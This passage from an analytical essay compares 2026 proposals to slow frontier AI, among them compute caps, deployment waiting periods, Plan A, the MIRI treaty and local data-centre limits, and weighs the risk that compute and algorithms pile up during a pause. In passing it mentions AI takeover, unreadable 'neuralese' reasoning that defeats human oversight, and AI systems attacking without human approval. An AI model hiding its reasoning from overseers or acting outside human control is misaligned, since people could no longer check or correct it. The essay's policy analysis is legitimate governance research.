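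The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. Given the 95 percent confidence interval for past algorithmic progress, the gain with flat compute could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 8.2-fold. The calculation also ignores staff, so it overstates the gain in a slump with large layoffs.

A cap on large runs lets methods improve the most, by 9.6-fold, which is about as much as the ninefold growth in chips over two years at the 2025 pace. Not all of this gain would be overhang, because developers would immediately use any method that worked at the permitted size. Only the methods that need larger runs would go unused until the cap ended. Gan's model omits this possibility, while Plan A would deliberately leave some published methods unused.

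In a post for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman doubts that a cap would push laboratories to do more research on algorithms. People who build ever larger training runs may not be good at inventing new methods, and a laboratory that could easily have made faster progress on algorithms would probably have done so already. That seems right about people, but chips are easier to move. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to that class of model fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. Researchers made up about 85 percent of the drop by shifting work to other models, and total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 percent.

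A ban on capability research would prevent that shift, if governments could enforce it. The experiments in *TasteVal* each ran on one chip, and inspectors could not watch every H100, so small experiments would probably continue in secret or be labelled safety research. They would yield far less than a laboratory's normal programme if most large gains depend on scale.

During a market slump, companies would decide for themselves how much research to keep. They would cut salaries and experiments to save money, but those with chips they could neither rent out nor return could run AI research agents on them for little more than the cost of electricity. This option hardly existed in earlier slumps, when research stopped once the researchers had left. Algorithms are therefore more likely to keep improving through a slump than the table implies, particularly at companies that still have enough experienced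 people to direct the agents.

A plateau might still last a long time. The move to the Transformer accounts for 72 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, so a few rare discoveries may matter more than steady refinement. If ending a plateau took another such discovery, running fewer experiments would prolong it.

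## Analyses of the pauses proposed in 2026

In 2026, researchers and AI executives published several detailed plans for slowing frontier AI. Larsen and Dean point out that a plan can slow development only by cutting one of its inputs or by making developers use their inputs less efficiently. The plans differ greatly in which inputs they cut, and so in what developers would have when the restrictions ended.

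| Proposal | What continues | What falls or stops | Intended ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute goes to customers | Chip purchases, revenue | All work on stronger models | Soon, when a rule that allows some training replaces it |
| Cap on capability research at 15 percent of compute | Chip purchases, revenue, some research | Compute for capability research, by about three quarters at first | After about a year, when an international deal replaces it |
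| Waiting period before a new model may do AI research | Every input except the help of the newest model | That help, for 60 to 90 days | Separately for each model, when its wait is over |
| Plan A | Chip production, published research | Use of dangerous algorithms, and later the growth of compute | Supervised development of superintelligence in about 2040 |
| MIRI agreement | Use of existing models | Large training runs, much AI research, chips outside inspection | No date, only once development is safe |
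| Local limits on data centres | Training and research | Construction in some places | Whenever voters or officials repeal them |

### Moving compute to customers

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe four kinds of rule that the United States could adopt without waiting for other countries. They work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. Their simplest option is a temporary halt in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. They see it as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation.

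This halt would stop experiments as well as training, so few new methods would accumulate. But companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers.

Suppose a laboratory pauses for six months at the point where AI can fully automate software engineering, and its compute doubles during the pause. By Gan's formula, it would then need 14.4 months to make the progress that would otherwise have taken 18, so the pause would delay completion by only 2.4 months. A 12-month pause would delay it by a little over five months.

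That calculation assumes a return to full speed, but Lifland and colleagues would follow the halt with minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. After a six-month halt in which its compute doubled, Gan's laboratory could follow its original path, six months late, with 25 percent of its compute. A 5 percent limit would therefore prevent a burst for as long as the government kept it in place. The government would also measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares, so it could release the unused compute gradually.

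Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research. This would discourage them from passing off capability research as safety research, because competitors would benefit too. However, some safety research also makes models more capable, and publishing it would let anyone use those methods later.

Instead of meeting minimum shares, companies could use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious option is to limit risk itself, for example to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging whether a company meets the limit. Companies could then go faster when they had good evidence of safety. That would be the most sensible way to end a pause, but it requires reliable risk estimates, which nobody yet knows how to make.

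### A cap at 15 percent of compute

In November, Larsen and Dean turned the idea of minimum shares into a cap on capability research. In their example of an AI company, 66 percent of compute goes to capability research and 19 percent to customers. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build better successors faster and faster.

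Because the cap is a percentage, it allows more research compute as companies buy chips. Lowering research's share from 66 to 15 percent cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. Research compute returns to its old level after about 13 months if a company's total compute doubles every six months, or after about 16 months if the total triples each year. The cap therefore sets research back by a little over a year of compute growth, which fits the estimated delay. Gan's equations give a somewhat shorter delay of about nine months for the stretch that takes 18 months at full speed.

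If the government lifted the cap in one day, research compute would rise 4.4-fold as soon as engineers reassigned the chips. In Gan's model, research would go about twice as fast. Any methods researchers had found that worked only in larger training runs would add to the jump.

Larsen and Dean think one extra year from the cap is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to negotiate a more durable agreement. An overhang would therefore become a problem if the negotiations failed and the cap expired.

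Enforcement is another weak point. Companies would log what every chip was doing, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them. Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too easy to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company could use 21 percent for research instead of 15.

Safety research may be able to get more compute without creating an overhang. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers taking that compute from customers and leaving capability research alone. Capabilities then arrive on their original dates, so no overhang accumulates. In the paper's main example, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability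 by at most one more percentage point.

That comparison shows that a government willing to accept only a short delay might get most of the benefit with no delay. It doesn't show that long delays are useless, because it is between rules that limit both the delay and the service customers lose. Customers would lose compute under this proposal, whereas they gain it under the AI Futures Project's proposals.

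### Amodei's essays and waiting periods

Amodei's proposals are much milder. In the September essay, he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he hopes to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

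The November essay proposes requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after a much stronger model is ready before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

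*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic maintained it throughout. These figures are medians with a lot of uncertainty.

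In the same model, by contrast, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic would make up more than nine tenths of the lost time because its researchers kept working and its chips stayed in use. This estimate comes from a forecasting model, however, and concerns a very short delay. A law that postponed individual training runs but left research alone would probably have a similarly small effect.

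Waiting periods don't restrict money, chips or staff. They only keep developers from using each new model for research until its wait ends. That rules out a large overhang, but it also explains why the delays are small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate and supposes, as an example, that six more generations of models lie ahead once AI starts improving itself. Six 14-day waits would add up to at most 12 weeks.

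A cap on research compute slows progress immediately, whereas a waiting period before deployment has more effect later, as models do more of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project favour using both if politics allows. Both need similar inspections. Lifland explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that a company could evade almost any such rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

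Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree partly about China. Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and building it safely seems possible. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can slow down and stay ahead because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That lead could allow a slowdown of some months. Lifland thinks safety requires many years, longer than any American lead would allow.

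### How Plan A slows development

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The authors expect superintelligence in 2030 if there is no deal. Under the deal, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

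Plan A mainly restricts software, through the consortium that can ban dangerous algorithms, so capability rises mostly through additional chips. According to the scenario's figures, which Forethought quotes, the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and by roughly 26 to 100 percent a year from 2034 to 2040. The real stock tripled in 2025, so growth in the scenario is faster than today's for several years before the limits slow it.

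Plan A's limits apply to robots as well as chips, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a summary of the plan. Rodriguez and Cox report that the world economy would still roughly double every year. The plan is therefore a slowdown only in comparison with an intelligence explosion.

The plan would not lift all the restrictions on a single day. Researchers would spend the decade working out how to control advanced AI, then hand over part of the work to systems they had good reason to trust.

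### Davidson's criticism of Plan A

In July 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought published the most detailed criticism of this design. He argues that Plan A lets compute build up while the deal is in force. The extra compute would help researchers make AI safer if the deal held, but if the deal collapsed, it would drive a much faster intelligence explosion than the one the deal had prevented.

In this estimate, compute grows fivefold a year for three years, reaching about 100 times its initial level by the start of 2033, and then grows more slowly, increasing about another 100 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times faster (5 × 5), and a 10,000-fold increase about 600 times faster (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625).

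| | Deal collapses in 2033 | Deal collapses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute relative to 2030 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Speed, if tenfold compute gives fivefold speed | 25 times | 625 times |
| Time for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Speed under Gan's assumption that fourfold compute doubles it | 10 times | 100 times |
| Time under Gan's assumption | 5 weeks | 4 days |

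The figure for 2040 is very uncertain even if the fivefold rule is right. Across the scenario's range of growth rates for its later years, the speed-up would be from about 240 to 1,600 times. The figure for 2033 depends on the unusually fast growth of the early years. If compute tripled each year instead, compute would be 27 times as large by 2033, and the explosion would be ten times as fast.

The larger estimates also assume that more compute speeds up nearly every part of AI research. But some experiments take a fixed amount of time whatever their budget, and researchers have to see one result before planning the next test. If 5 percent of a year's research consists of steps that nobody can shorten, those steps alone take 18 days, and the explosion of 2040 would last almost three weeks instead of 14 hours. This objection weakens the 600-fold estimate much more than the 25-fold one. Three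 weeks would still be too short for governments to pass most laws or agree on most treaties.

None of these figures includes the published algorithms that the consortium had banned by then, which a violator could also start using.

Plan A would also increase the number of projects that could start an intelligence explosion. At present only a few companies have both the chips and the knowledge. In the 2030s, many more companies and countries would have enough chips, and the required research would be public. Davidson draws two conclusions from this:

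- **The pause becomes less stable.** One secret project could reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A country that feared this would be tempted to go first.
- **A collapse becomes more dangerous.** Several projects might race one another at a speed that left no time for safety work.

The number of projects can matter a great deal even when each is fairly trustworthy. If each project independently has a 1 percent chance of breaking the rules in any year, the chance of at least one violation in ten years is 26 percent with three projects and 95 percent with 30. Inspectors would catch some violations early, but they would have less time to do so as compute grew, just as in Gan's model of two countries.

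How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were coming anyway and were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction were 10 percent, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise exist. Despite these objections, Davidson is sympathetic to the plan as a whole.

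### The reply: destroying the compute

The AI Futures Project knew about the problem before publishing because Davidson had raised it in comments on a draft, and the plan includes a response. For that response, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points to the scenario's supplements and to what the project calls mutually assured compute destruction.

Under Plan A, the United States and China each make their compute easy for the other to disable. The United States builds almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips work only while they keep receiving encrypted permission from China. China builds its data centres in Canada and depends on American permission in the same way. If either country breaks the deal, the other withholds permission and destroys the data centres. Plan A is the only one of these designs that is meant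 to remove the unused compute before anyone can use it if the pause ends suddenly.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's criticism constructive, and on a Lawfare podcast Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, also took up Davidson's feedback. Davidson accepts that the threat is central to the plan but sees three difficulties with it.

The other side must detect a violation very quickly, because a delay of several days could be too long if an intelligence explosion takes two weeks or less. The violator could also copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres, which would give it a head start in the race to rebuild.

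Destroying the compute might also be hard. A country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and send troops to protect its data centres. The arrangement gets complicated with more than two powers. For example, if Europe's data centres were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could join the race and keep them. Destruction would also leave China relatively weaker. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent, but after the destruction both would have only the chips they keep in storage, and China stores only a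 tenth as many as the United States.

The countries would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A president who had not negotiated the deal might hesitate for a few days, and that delay could let the cheating succeed.

A threat can deter even if it might not be carried out. A country that was doing well under the deal might not risk its whole economy even if the chance of the other side attacking were only one in five. But a country would be most tempted to break the deal when it believed that a few days' lead would decide everything, which is also when Plan A most depends on the threat. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but it would also make a false alarm catastrophic.

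The safeguards described in the reply are therefore meant to prevent a collapse from releasing the overhang, but they don't make the overhang smaller. Practical tests of how fast inspectors can detect a hidden training run and how reliably one country can switch off another's chips would make these safeguards easier to judge.

### Restricting chips, research or both

The main drawback of Davidson's alternative, restricting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, is its effect on safety. Developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in readable text, but with less compute they would be under pressure to build smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read.

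Davidson suggests favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, because they would be of little use to a small secret project if they leaked. This is more practical if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the gains came from such methods.

In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the scenario similarly proposed that governments tightly restrict the supply of compute but let research on algorithms continue, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another participant worried that researchers would find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted restrictions on sharing discoveries. The project's side replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the dangers of AI.

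The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about the size of the one that produced DeepSeek's V3. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent in one place would have to keep them at a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing models.

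Lifland treats this treaty, which *AI 2040* calls Plan S, as a serious alternative to Plan A. The treaty has no end date and would last until the parties believed that development could safely resume. Some supporters hope it would last more than 25 years.

Algorithms would accumulate much more slowly under the MIRI agreement than under Plan A, because most of the relevant research would be illegal. Researchers would also lose experience with large training runs and move to other work. The effect on the stock of chips is less clear. Inspectors would track new chips, but companies could still buy them to serve customers, so the stock might grow as long as people found new uses for old models.

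Slow improvement can also add up over such a long pause. If chips gained only 10 percent a year in performance per dollar, a fifth of the recent rate, the same money would buy about 11 times as much compute after 25 years. The MIRI agreement would leave a much smaller overhang than Plan A after three years, but its overhang would not be negligible after 25.

### Local limits on data centres

American voters have already started to restrict data centres, one of the inputs to AI development. By CNBC's count, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and they sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Residents' objections were mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution.

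Local bans on building data centres reduce compute without restricting how companies use it. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses half for capability research. If bans leave it with 67, it can still put 50 into capability research by cutting everything else from 50 to 17. Customers and safety researchers would then bear the whole loss. Companies can also build in another county or country. Because large data centres take years to build, a ban has little effect on compute that arrives next year.

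*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* rejects three ways to slow AI because they have serious drawbacks: a moratorium on data centres by itself, a tax on AI output, and a six-month pause in training. It recommends a cap on the compute that companies use for research.

Local limits do have the advantage of creating little overhang, because developers would have fewer chips and be free to use them all. If voters later changed their minds, construction would take a year or more, so compute would increase gradually.

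### Which designs resemble a market slump

Of the pauses proposed in 2026, local limits on data centres come closest to affecting chips as a deep market slump would, but they would have to spread much further to match it. Unlike a slump, they leave investors just as willing to fund research.

Of the proposed pauses, the MIRI agreement comes closest to a market-driven plateau in its effects on research and people. Investors would have little reason to fund better models, research teams would break up, and chipmakers would lose the customers who buy chips for training. A version that also limited chip production would resemble a market slump in nearly every input to AI development. The main difference would be its ban on large training runs, which companies in a slump could still carry out if they had the money.

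A pause that sends all compute to customers, or one that caps research at 15 percent of compute, is more like a plateau in which existing products still sell well. When either pause ended, though, developers could use their extra chips without first finding a new method.

Of the proposed pauses, Plan A differs most from a slump, at least until 2033. Under the plan, compute grows faster than it did in 2025, public research gives more companies the knowledge to use it, and the consortium sets aside methods that a violator could apply immediately.

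Bostrom's list of dangers includes explosive progress after a pause and a pause that never ends, and a design that reduces one of these risks tends to increase the other. Plan A is the most exposed to explosive progress. A pause that shrinks the industry is less likely to end explosively but more likely to become permanent, because fewer companies would be left to campaign for lifting it. The MIRI agreement carries more risk of becoming permanent, although its supporters may accept that risk, since many of them fear superintelligence more than a very long delay.
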